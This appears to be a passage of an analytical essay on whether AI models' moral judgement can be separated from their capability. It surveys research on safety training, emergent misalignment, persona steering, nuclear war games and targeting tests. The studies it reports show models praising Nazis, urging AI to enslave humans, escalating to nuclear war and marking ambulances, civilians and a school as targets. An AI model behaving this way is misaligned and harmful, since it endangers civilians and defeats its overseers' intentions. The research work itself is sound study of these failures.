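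Varying the cases can help testers check whether a model understands its objections. Suppose a model has learned to object whenever a plan mentions both shelling and civilians. It would give the right answer about the district in the earlier example. A tester could detect this by adding that every civilian left the district a week ago. A model that understood the objection would then drop it or at least weaken it. The tester could then mention, in a list of deliveries, that the hospital there ordered food this morning for 40 patients. A model that understands the case should infer that people are still inside.

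Descartes had a similar idea in the seventeenth century. According to Freire and colleagues, he accepted that a machine might utter particular words when prompted, but thought that only a being with reason could answer sensibly in endlessly varied circumstances. Modern models come much closer to passing his test than he thought any machine could. If a model's verdicts changed in the right way across thousands of unfamiliar cases, it would be very hard to argue that it was merely repeating its training text. It might still be predicting what a thoughtful person would say, without having a view of its own.

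A model may understand a case but leave out a consideration because nobody asked for a complete list. Zhu and Lazar argue that this happened in the original rubric test. Low scores, like high ones, therefore don't settle whether a model has moral understanding.

### Other explanations for a correlation

Even if researchers had perfect tests and found that more capable models were more ethical, this would not show that ability and ethics come from one source. Companies tend to give their most capable models more post-training, and much of it is meant to make them behave well. A company that spends heavily on making a model good at coding may also spend heavily on making it polite, careful and fair.

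A simple calculation shows how misleading this could be. Let *r*ₐₑ be the correlation between ability and ethics across a group of models, *r*ₐₜ the correlation between ability and the amount of post-training, and *r*ₑₜ the correlation between ethics and the amount of post-training. The correlation between ability and ethics that remains after allowing for post-training is

(*r*ₐₑ − *r*ₐₜ*r*ₑₜ) / √((1 − *r*ₐₜ²)(1 − *r*ₑₜ²))

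If ability and ethics each correlate at 0.8 with post-training and at 0.64 with each other, the numerator of the partial correlation is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0. The 0.64 correlation would look like good evidence for step 3, but post-training would account for all of it.

Training choices can also hide a real benefit of capability. If one company trains a very capable model to refuse almost any request that involves breaking a rule, that model will do badly on a test like the one in *Blind Refusal*, and the correlation across companies may vanish. Models from the same family are not independent evidence, because they usually share much of their training. The five versions of GPT-5.4 behaved so similarly that counting them as five separate models would give one company's choices too much influence on the result.

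Companies rarely publish enough detail about their post-training for outsiders to correct for it. A better approach is to vary size and training separately, as Ganguli and colleagues did when they compared models of several sizes after different amounts of post-training. They found that larger size and more post-training each helped models avoid bias when asked to. Comparisons between finished products can't separate these effects, so experiments that alter one model's training are a more direct test of whether its ethics and abilities depend on each other.

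## Whether a model's ethics can be changed without loss of ability

Step 5 is the claim that nobody can remove a model's moral intuitions without making it less able. The most direct way to test it is to change one model's training and compare its conduct and abilities before and after. Researchers have done this repeatedly since about 2021, though mostly to answer other questions.

### What the "Pareto improvement" measured

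The February version of the inseparability claim relied on a "Pareto improvement" that Anthropic had reported. A Pareto improvement makes something better in at least one respect and worse in none. Anthropic (2023) used the phrase for a graph of crowdworkers' ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, but the claim's author took the two measures to be good behaviour and general capability.

The graph comes from Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*. They trained some models on people's judgements of which replies were less harmful, and others on a model's judgements, which it based on written principles. Crowdworkers then chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply at each step. From these choices the researchers calculated Elo scores, like those of chess players. On the usual Elo scale, if one model's score is *D* points higher than another's, the probability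 that a worker prefers it is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A lead of 100 points means workers prefer the model about 64 per cent of the time. The models trained on written principles scored higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness than those trained on people's judgements.

This result compares two ways of making a model harmless. It doesn't cover models without harmlessness training, and neither score measures mathematics, coding or planning. But the same experiment also included models trained only to be helpful, and workers found them both more helpful and more harmful than models trained on people's judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

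There is better evidence for the claim in an earlier paper from the same company, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers tested models on general knowledge, common sense and story completion before and after training them to be helpful and harmless. Small models got worse, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters got better when they answered without seeing examples first, and did about as well as before when they had seen some. The researchers called the improvement an "alignment bonus".

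However, the "before" models had received only pretraining, so the training taught them to answer questions like an assistant as well as to avoid harm. Learning to answer like an assistant could easily account for the whole bonus. Bai and colleagues presume that their models became better at programming because they learned to follow instructions. They also found that giving a couple of worked examples to a coding model that had not had this training helped slightly more than the training did.

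*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) found that modest steps to improve behaviour, such as prompting, did not harm the performance of large models. This doesn't show that removing the good behaviour would reduce their ability.

### Models trained only to be helpful

A better comparison is with a model trained to be a good assistant but not trained to be harmless. Developers make such "helpful-only" models for research, and Anthropic's constitutional method started from one. The researchers sent it requests designed to provoke harmful replies, then told it to criticise and rewrite its answers.

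In one of their examples, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. When the researchers ask what is wrong with this reply, the model answers that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. It then writes a new reply that advises against the hacking. The researchers used rewritten replies like this one to train the next model.

The helpful-only model evidently had enough moral knowledge to find fault with its own advice, but it had given the advice anyway. This is very close to the dissociation that would refute the strong reading of the inseparability claim. It also fits the distinction between analytical and practical moral competence, because the later training mainly changed when the model used moral knowledge it already had.

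Bai and colleagues also had pretrained and helpful-only models choose the better of two replies without telling them which one was at fault, and larger models did this better. Moral knowledge therefore seems to grow with ability even in models that nobody has trained to be harmless. The models' criticisms are weaker evidence, because the researchers' question told the model that something was wrong, so finding the fault may have taken little insight. Bai and colleagues also admit that the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated.

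Helpfulness and harmlessness can also conflict. If someone wants to rob a bank, for example, the more useful advice is usually more harmful. In their earlier paper, Bai and colleagues trained separate models to predict which reply a worker would choose. A model trained only on choices about helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting which reply was less harmful. Larger models handled the conflict better. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in their smallest model and by 1.5 per cent in their largest. A capable model can therefore learn both, or helpfulness alone.

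The 2022 conversation ratings do not test military planning, and those models were far weaker than today's. Comparing current models with and without harmlessness training on difficult planning tasks would be more informative.

### Safety training that lowers reasoning scores

Some later experiments found the opposite of an alignment bonus. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started with s1.1-32B, an open model that other researchers had trained to reason at length before answering. They then trained it for safety on 1,000 examples, using either of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, the model thinks very briefly and refuses. In SafeChain, it reasons at length first. The researchers measured accuracy on tests of mathematics and advanced science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer:

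| Stage of training | Average reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then safety training with SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| Then safety training with DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Safety training lowered the model's accuracy by 7 points with one dataset and 31 with the other. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way to avoid such losses, defines the "safety tax" as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training.

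If the tax is real, removing a model's restraints should leave it at least as able as before, which is the opposite of the prediction in step 5. But the size of the tax varies widely. Another model, DeepSeek32B, lost only about 1 point on the science test after training with SafeChain, although its harmful answers also fell less, from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. Huang and colleagues note that the SafeChain paper had reported better reasoning on some tests after such training.

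Results from a third model, LIMO32B, suggest that learning to be safe may not be what reduces ability. Training with SafeChain lowered its science score by 8 points, while its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. Any further training on a narrow set of examples can disturb what a model has already learned, and 1,000 examples of shortened reasoning might well teach a model to think less about mathematics too. But brevity may not fully explain the loss, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter reasoning in the safety examples gave a better balance of safety and ability. It also describes a method that leaves the weights most important for reasoning unchanged during safety training. If that works well, at least some of a model's reasoning can be separated from its restraint.

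These experiments also used a fairly narrow notion of ethics. For example, Huang and colleagues treat a request for the f-word in Spanish as harmful. After training with SafeChain, the model still tried to answer but no longer gave the right word. A model can learn to refuse such requests without learning anything about right and wrong, so the safety tax is weak evidence about moral judgement.

The first two rows of the table, which show the effect of training in reasoning, may be more important. This training raised the model's accuracy by 23 points and more than tripled its rate of harmful answers. It may just have weakened the model's earlier training to refuse. But if moral restraint came with the ability to reason, better reasoning should have helped to preserve it.

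### Emergent misalignment

The experiments above made models more or less willing to help with harmful requests, but another kind of experiment produced models that volunteer harmful ideas. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect the researchers first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (gave the finished model some further training) on 6,000 programming tasks. In each, a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

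Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as the researchers expected. Unexpectedly, it also praised Nazi ideology, gave dangerous advice and said that AI should enslave humans when asked innocent questions unrelated to programming. On eight test questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning roughly harmful or malicious. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The newer GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time after the same training. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

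They also trained three comparison models:

- One learned from similar tasks with secure code.
- One learned from the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security.
- One learned to comply with harmful requests instead of refusing them.

None of the three became broadly misaligned in the same way, even though the second model's code was just as insecure. Betley and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the apparent intention behind the code. It is malicious for an assistant to secretly give a trusting user bad code, but not to supply a teacher with examples of it.

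The third model shows that refusing harmful requests and having decent values are different things. It would help with a crime if asked but didn't suggest any. The models trained on secret flaws mostly still refused openly harmful requests, but they gave malicious answers to people who had asked for nothing bad. A developer could therefore make a model either obedient or malicious without making it both.

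Later studies produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even sequences of numbers such as 666. In most model families, larger models became misaligned more often, perhaps because they are better at drawing a general lesson from narrow examples.

### Whether the misaligned models stay able

Betley and colleagues discarded incoherent answers, so the misaligned models were not just producing nonsense. But a model can write clearly and still have become worse at mathematics or planning. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) complain in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that studies of emergent misalignment often fail to distinguish malice from lost ability. Their benchmark, EMERGE, tests for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and excludes questions too close to the model's training data. Comparison models they trained on the same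 prompts, but with good answers, showed almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning on a narrow subject is not enough to cause the effect.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) also measured ability in *Knowingly Wrong*. They fine-tuned the model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, none of which contained anything harmful. The wrong answers ranged from small errors to nonsense. As the mathematics answers used in training got worse, misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4 per cent to over 60 per cent. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, hardly changed. A few of the models trained on trivia scored slightly lower, but the drop didn't grow as the training answers got worse.

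This is a strong counterexample to the idea that a model can't lose its ethics without losing ability, but the models did become less useful in the subject they had been trained on. When they had to write out answers to new questions in that subject, they gave wrong ones. They still had the knowledge, because they assigned more probability to the right answer when it was on a list. Their general knowledge was also intact.

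In a second experiment, the researchers taught the model one false fact at a time, using 12 facts from the news. The training data either contained instructions to assert the falsehood or described a whole world in which it was true. The second method produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. With the first method, the models that kept the most belief in the true fact became the most misaligned (a correlation of 0.96, with a fact about Pluto as the one clear exception). The researchers measured belief by how much higher the true fact scored than the false one on a truth detector applied to the model's internal activity.

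### Characters inside the model

Training a model on secretly flawed code can lead it to praise Nazis. The leading explanation is that the model already contains many characters, as Lazar's hypothesis about pretraining suggests, and the new training strengthens a bad one. A malicious assistant would write insecure code and would also advise users to harm themselves. An easy way for the model to get better at writing insecure code is to become more like that assistant in general.

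Researchers can test this by looking at a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Runjin Chen and four colleagues (2025) found directions in these activations, which they call persona vectors, for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Moving the activations along such a direction strengthens or weakens the trait. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI describe a "toxic persona" feature that is stronger in misaligned models. Strengthening this feature makes a model more misaligned, and weakening it has the opposite effect. The researchers could also reverse the misalignment by training the model on a small amount of harmless data, even on an unrelated subject.

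*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looks for the origin of these characters. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and weakening them brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web pages from a pretraining collection for the text that activated these features most, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

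If this account is right, a model's character is fairly separate from its knowledge. The model uses the same facts about chemistry, law and human feelings whether it plays a villain or a polite assistant, just as one novelist can write both characters. A small amount of harmless training can also reverse the misalignment, and so little training would be unlikely to restore lost abilities. This suggests that misalignment leaves the model's abilities intact.

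But the persona account also gives the inseparability claim some support, because it suggests that changing one of a model's values tends to change others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow bad habit equally well while behaving much better elsewhere, and found no strong example. A model that an army trained to ignore civilian deaths might also lie to the army's own officers, which would make it much less reliable even if its test scores stayed the same.

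The bundles are not completely fixed. Domingues and colleagues found that models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which of the eight bad behaviours they showed, so misaligned models probably don't all develop the same character. Betley and colleagues also cite experiments in which suppressing the relevant features during fine-tuning greatly reduced the spread of misalignment. Their results with a model that wrote insecure code for teachers suggest that an army might avoid this spread by giving a respectable reason for what it wants. Soldiers are taught to kill where killing is considered lawful and necessary, and most of them don't become murderers at home. Experiments with computer code can't show whether the same would hold for a model that learns to plan strikes on towns.

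### Moral concepts before post-training

The persona experiments concern what a model does. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined how models represent moral ideas and when they acquire them. They used a theory that Haidt helped to develop, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern they calculated a direction in the model's activations. The one for care, for example, is

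**v** = (average activation for scenarios about care) − (average activation for comparison scenarios)

They then checked whether a model's activations for Reddit posts lay further along this direction when people had labelled the posts as being about care. They tested seven models that had received only pretraining, and the post-trained version of each.

All five directions worked to some extent in all seven pretrained models. Post-training changed how clearly the models separated the concerns, and the changes differed between model families. In one Llama model, care became much more distinct, while in one Qwen model all five concerns became less distinct. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training rearranges moral structure that is already there. Some of the separations were weak, however. For these, it is certain only that a randomly chosen post about the concern would outscore a comparison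 post more than 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A model could also recognise that a post is about cruelty without judging the cruelty wrong.

The researchers then altered the activations directly. If **h** is the model's activation at some point, they replaced it with

**h** + α**v**

where α sets the strength of the change and can be negative. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the model's answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to α. Some changes also altered its answers about political ideology, as one would expect from the links between moral concerns and politics in people. Small changes left general ability intact on MMLU.

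This supports part of step 3, since moral concepts come from the same pretraining as everything else. But it is evidence against step 5, because the researchers could reduce the influence of care on a model's answers without making the model noticeably less able. We can't tell from the questionnaire whether a model less influenced by care would still accurately predict how much *other people* care.

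### Refusals, values and knowledge

An officer who wants a more compliant model could be asking its makers to stop it from refusing, change its values or erase its moral knowledge. These changes would have very different consequences.

Stopping a model from refusing seems to reduce its ability only a little. Developers can leave refusals out from the start, as they do with helpful-only models, and fine-tuning can make openly available models refuse less. This is enough to address the officials' fear that Claude would refuse during an operation, and it leaves the model's understanding of ethics in place.

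Changing a model's values is riskier, as emergent misalignment shows, but a military customer would want a model with the values of a disciplined officer, not a malicious model like those in the experiments. Anthropic has considered something like this. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Such a model would still have values, as Uren thinks it must, but they would differ from the ones Anthropic normally chooses.

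On the weak reading, step 5 means that a capable model must know what people consider right and wrong. Testing this would require erasing a model's moral knowledge, which none of the experiments described here attempts. The helpful-only model could still explain what was wrong with hacking the wifi, and Yu and colleagues changed how much a moral concept affected the answers without deleting it from the weights.

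For a proper test, researchers would remove a model's ability to tell cruel acts from kind ones, then ask it to forecast how a town would react to shelling. To check that they had not just damaged the model generally, they could remove a similar amount of knowledge about something irrelevant, such as cooking, from a second copy and compare the two forecasts. The first copy would very probably do worse, but an army would have no reason to remove this ability, because it could get an obedient model without doing so.

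## What language models do in war games and targeting tests

The training experiments altered a model and then compared its conduct with its ability. Researchers can also put unaltered, released models in charge of a simulated war. These tests come closest to the original claim, which was about simulating battles.

### Leaders with nuclear weapons

In January 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and five colleagues published an early war-game study in which five language models ran fictional countries. Semafor's *AI models consistently favor using nuclear weapons in war games* (2024) reported that the models started arms races, used nuclear weapons and were far more aggressive than people tend to be in similar situations. One model, a version of GPT-4, justified a nuclear attack by saying "We have it! Let's use it." This version had received only pretraining, so it had no settled character.

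Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave a harder task to three more capable models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two players led rival nuclear powers loosely based on those of the Cold War. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match.

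The models chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number that the models couldn't see. Surrender was −95, a return to the starting positions was 0, the first use of tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones for the battlefield) was 450, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and the opponent couldn't tell.

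| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons (% of games) | 86 | 79 | 64 |
| Threatened all-out nuclear attack or went further (% of games) | 64 | 29 | 36 |
| Reached all-out nuclear war (% of games) | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| Won against other models (% of games) | 67 | 33 | 50 |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against its copy, so 86 per cent is 12 out of 14. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident made an already extreme choice worse. Gemini chose it deliberately once. *To Nuke or Not to Nuke* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites Payne for a much higher figure, 95 per cent "nuclear-threshold crossing". In Payne's results, 95 per cent is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting their forces on alert.

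These models could clearly simulate an opponent. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts of its opponent's next move were off by only 85 points on average. Claude also used its reputation skilfully. At low levels of escalation its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but at higher levels it usually acted more violently than it had announced.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost all four of those games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. The model's ability was the same throughout, so ability can't explain why it used them less often in games without a deadline. Payne points out that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the whole explanation.

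### Moral language in the models' reasoning

Payne found that GPT-5.2's reasoning showed a concern for ethics both when it was passive and when it was ruthless. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". An accident turned the campaign into all-out war.

GPT-5.2 applied the moral distinction between military and civilian targets even as it decided to use nuclear weapons. But in the same passage it also gave a strategic reason for limiting its targets, which was to avoid provoking attacks on either side's homeland. When a limit is both moral and prudent, we can't tell which reason a model is following. The same problem applies to Claude's refusal to go beyond threats of all-out war. Payne thinks Claude learned this limit, because the other two models reached all-out war,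 but a player who wants to win also has good reason not to destroy the world.

Most of the reasoning Payne quotes from Claude is about credibility. In one game Claude described both sides as being in a dangerous spiral but escalated sharply anyway, arguing that backing down would show every rival that pressure worked. None of the three models ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even a symbolic one when losing.

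This behaviour doesn't show the models' considered view of nuclear war, because Payne had told them to play national leaders, one of them described as unpredictable. An officer who launches missiles in a seminar exercise isn't endorsing a real launch. A model that wouldn't play a ruthless leader would also be less useful for simulating one. Payne's games are therefore better evidence of the middle reading's weakness than of how models would behave in a real crisis, because the models could reason in detail about nuclear war without concluding, or at least without saying, that it was wrong.

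### Whether the list of options causes the escalation

Chen and colleagues argue that ready-made crises and lists of actions can draw a model's attention to nuclear weapons. If several of the 30 options are nuclear, a model may treat the game as being about using nuclear weapons. Small changes in the instructions can also affect escalation. When Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter repeated Rivera's experiment in 2025, they asked the models for private thoughts about how to reduce the risk of escalation, and the models escalated substantially less.

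To avoid this problem, Chen and colleagues used Civilization V, a strategy game in which players also manage an economy, diplomacy and research. A language model sets the general strategy and a conventional program moves the units. The model adjusts many settings, including one for nuclear weapons. A value of 0 forbids them, 50 is the default, and 100 always permits them if the tactical conditions are right. The researchers took 130 moments when a model had raised this setting or put it very high. They had 13 models replay each moment three times under each of eight versions of the instructions.

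With the original instructions, the models raised the setting by an average of between 0.4 and 7.4 points, depending on the model. These increases are small, given that the researchers had picked moments when an earlier model had escalated. Unless the instructions mentioned ethics, most models never used explicit ethical reasoning, and the model that used it most often did so only 3.6 per cent of the time. The researchers searched for words such as "moral" and "war crime", which could miss ethical reasoning phrased differently, but a check of 200 passages without these words found it in only 1 per cent.

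The researchers then told the models to consider the ethical impact of their decisions and mentioned the harm nuclear weapons do to civilians. This lowered the setting by 9.5 points on average. A general reminder without the example had done little in earlier tests. Even with the specific reminder and no other change, only 27.7 per cent of the models' reasoning contained ethical terms. When those terms appeared, the models often weighed ethics against the need to deter an enemy or the seriousness of their situation. One model, Gemma-4, discussed ethics when prompted but hardly changed its decisions.

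If moral judgement came automatically with skill at complex decisions, the models shouldn't have needed the ethical reminder. A defender of the inseparability claim can reply that nuclear weapons are ordinary pieces in Civilization, and that decent people use them there without hesitation. Chen and colleagues tried to rule this out by telling the models that their actions had real effects. This made no reliable difference on average, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash it almost cancelled the reminder's effect. But the researchers admit that they couldn't reliably convince the models of this, so the test doesn't fully rule out the reply.

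Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues for the view that stronger reasoning does not reliably reduce catastrophic or deceptive behaviour in such simulations. This fits the results of the public goods games, in which reasoning models cooperated less than ordinary ones.

### Knowing the law of war and following it

A country under attack may be justified in escalating. The law of war gives a clearer standard for judging a model's choices, because it forbids attacks on civilians whatever the reason for the war. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, and counted how often they chose civilian targets. All three did so in some simulations. LLaMA chose about 3.5 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini about 0.9.

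Models can answer questions about this law correctly. A user reportedly asked GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot, which runs on Google's Gemini, about a commander who orders a second missile to kill two survivors clinging to a wrecked boat. According to Straight Arrow News' *The military's new AI says 'hypothetical' boat strike scenario 'unambiguously illegal'*, the chatbot answered that the order was illegal and that a service member would have to disobey it. The report relies on a Reddit post and an unnamed military source who tried a similar question. If it is accurate, a model used by the military could identify an unlawful order. But the user asked directly whether the order was lawful, and planners usually ask only for a plan.

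### Marking targets in drone and satellite images

In November 2026 Vals AI, a San Francisco company that tests AI models, published a study of how models respond to requests for help with targeting. Its title, according to IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*, is "Frontier Models Have Few Guardrails Around Autonomous Weapons". The researchers, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, built a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine with soldiers, civilians, villages and ambulances. They produced nearly 200 simulated drone views of it and asked 14 models to mark military targets.

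NDTV and Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* give the results for eight of the models when the researchers asked plainly:

| Model | Company | Responses that marked at least one target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 78 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 78 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 73 |
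| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 6 |

Ability doesn't explain this order. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are both among their companies' strongest models, but their rates differ by 65 percentage points, while Opus 5.5's rate is only 7 points from that of the much smaller Inkling. GPT-6 Astra's low rate doesn't show that it couldn't do the task. Compliance depended heavily on how the researchers presented the request, and Astra marked targets in 92 per cent of its responses when they presented it another way. No automatic filter stopped any request, so any restraint came from the models themselves.

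A marked target might be a tank, so these rates don't show how often the models endangered civilians. But Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 civilians. Several models marked surrendering soldiers.

The researchers also used real satellite photographs of Minab in southern Iran, where a primary school stands next to a military compound. On 28 February 2026 an American strike hit the school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that the researchers counted the school as marked if a model drew a box that covered the building or placed a point inside its outline. Opus 5.5 marked it in 22 of 32 trials, or 69 per cent. With so few trials the true rate could be from about 50 to 85 per cent, but NDTV reports that the observed rate was twice that of any other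 company's model. The test doesn't show that Claude or any other model had a part in the real strike.

OpenAI's three models never marked the school when asked plainly. CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models usually refused such requests or returned empty lists, so this result doesn't show that they recognised the school. When the researchers presented the task differently, one of the three marked it 41 per cent of the time.

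Anthropic called the results "not acceptable". Its spokesperson said that the examples clearly broke the company's rules, that the company bans users who do such things, and that it had begun work on further safeguards before the report appeared. He also repeated the view the company had expressed in its dispute with the Pentagon, that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

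### Whether willingness moved without ability

Vals also compared older and newer models. According to NDTV, Claude marked a target in 6 per cent of satellite responses with Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and in 92 per cent with Opus 5.5. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44 to 13 per cent.

The figures for Claude, 6 and 92 per cent, need some caution. CNews reports the same two figures for how GPT-6 Astra's drone responses changed when the task was presented differently. The match may be a coincidence, but the two pairs are easy to confuse.

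If the figures are right, they are evidence against the idea that ability determines willingness. Newer models are generally more capable than the ones they replace. Claude became much more willing to mark targets as it improved, while Grok became less willing, so improvement alone can't explain both changes. Part of Claude's increase could come from better image recognition, since a model can't mark a military compound it doesn't recognise in a satellite photograph. But better image recognition should have raised Grok's rate too.

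Vals's researchers blame the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which they say lacks the earlier version's emphasis on peacefulness. The timing fits, and the explanation would support the view that developers choose much of a model's ethics in post-training. But it is a guess, because two models released many months apart probably differ in many other ways. Anthropic could test it by training two copies of one model, each on a different version of the constitution, and showing both the same photographs.

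A full test of whether models' willingness to pick targets is independent of their ability to pick them well would measure both in the same models. Vals measured whether models agreed to pick targets but not how well they picked them. Anthropic has separately tested how well its models analyse intelligence for targeting. In those tests, Claude Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess material that a human analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read. Anthropic regards these results as a rough comparison between models, not a measure of how they would perform in realistic settings.

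### Mistakes, disbelief and instructions

The models might have marked the school because they took it for part of the military compound. Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point when he said that the test assesses Claude's image recognition, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. In *Could AI Have Recommended Bombing an Iranian School?*, Penn asked five earlier models to describe a satellite image of the site and say whether they saw any military or police activity. From their answers, he judged that Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro might have designated the school as a valid target, and that GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 Plus would not. The test was informal, but it suggests that some models misread the image even when they aren't asked to choose a target.

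If Opus 5.5 marked a school as a target because it mistook the building for a barracks, it made a factual error rather than a moral one, and its answer doesn't show whether it would knowingly mark a school. A researcher could check what the model believed by asking it, in a separate conversation, what the building is. If it answered "a school" but still marked the building when asked for targets, that would be a clear dissociation between reasoning ability and ethical judgement.

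But how careful someone is about a mistake can also depend on what they value. Let *p* be the probability that a building is military, *V* the value of hitting it if it is, and *C* the harm of hitting it if it is a school. Marking the building is worthwhile only if

*pV* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*V* + *C*)

If hitting the school would be 100 times as bad as hitting a military building would be good, a model should be more than 99 per cent sure that a building is military before marking it. If the two count equally, 50 per cent is enough. Two models that recognise buildings equally well could therefore treat the same doubtful building differently because they weigh the lives inside differently. The photographs date from 2024 and 2025, and according to Albeu one of them shows a playground with children, which should have made a careful model less sure.

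Another possible excuse is that the model thinks the scene is invented and so sees no harm in marking people. In one case quoted by CNews, Opus 5.5 refused to mark targets partly because the images were so realistic that it couldn't rule out their real use, so its beliefs about the images apparently can affect its answers. But they don't seem to explain its answers about the school. It marked the building in 22 of 32 trials when the researchers told it that the photographs were real, and in 23 of 32 under a different presentation. It may not have believed the researchers, though, and they could have missed a moderate difference with so few trials.

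The researchers asked for military targets, sometimes for no more than three, so a model that marked a tank was following instructions. Many people think it is right to help an army defend its country, so a model that helps doesn't necessarily lack moral judgement. Claude does break its maker's rules if it helps, since Anthropic announced in October that Claude may not be used to build targeting software. Vals tested commercial models, and the versions that companies supply to armed forces may behave differently.

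According to UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets*, the models usually refused when the researchers asked them to decide on a strike. They complied much more often when asked to do a smaller task that could lead to the same strike, such as marking a target or reporting whether people were visible. This difference could reflect a real moral distinction, like the one between a weapons officer and a map-maker, or the models may only have learned to refuse requests that sound violent.

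In another test, the researchers asked models whether an image showed any people. If a model said yes, they showed it the same place after an air strike, then showed it more images. Most models kept answering after seeing the dead. Opus 5.5 stopped after reporting four adults, who were either civilians or surrendering soldiers, and two small children. It wrote that its answers seemed to be confirming strikes on people, and added, "I won't keep doing that, and I'm troubled that I didn't stop sooner."

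That refusal is some of the best evidence in these tests for the strong reading. The model worked out what its answers were for and objected without being told to. But it did so only after explosives had apparently killed six people, and most of the other models carried on despite having the same evidence.
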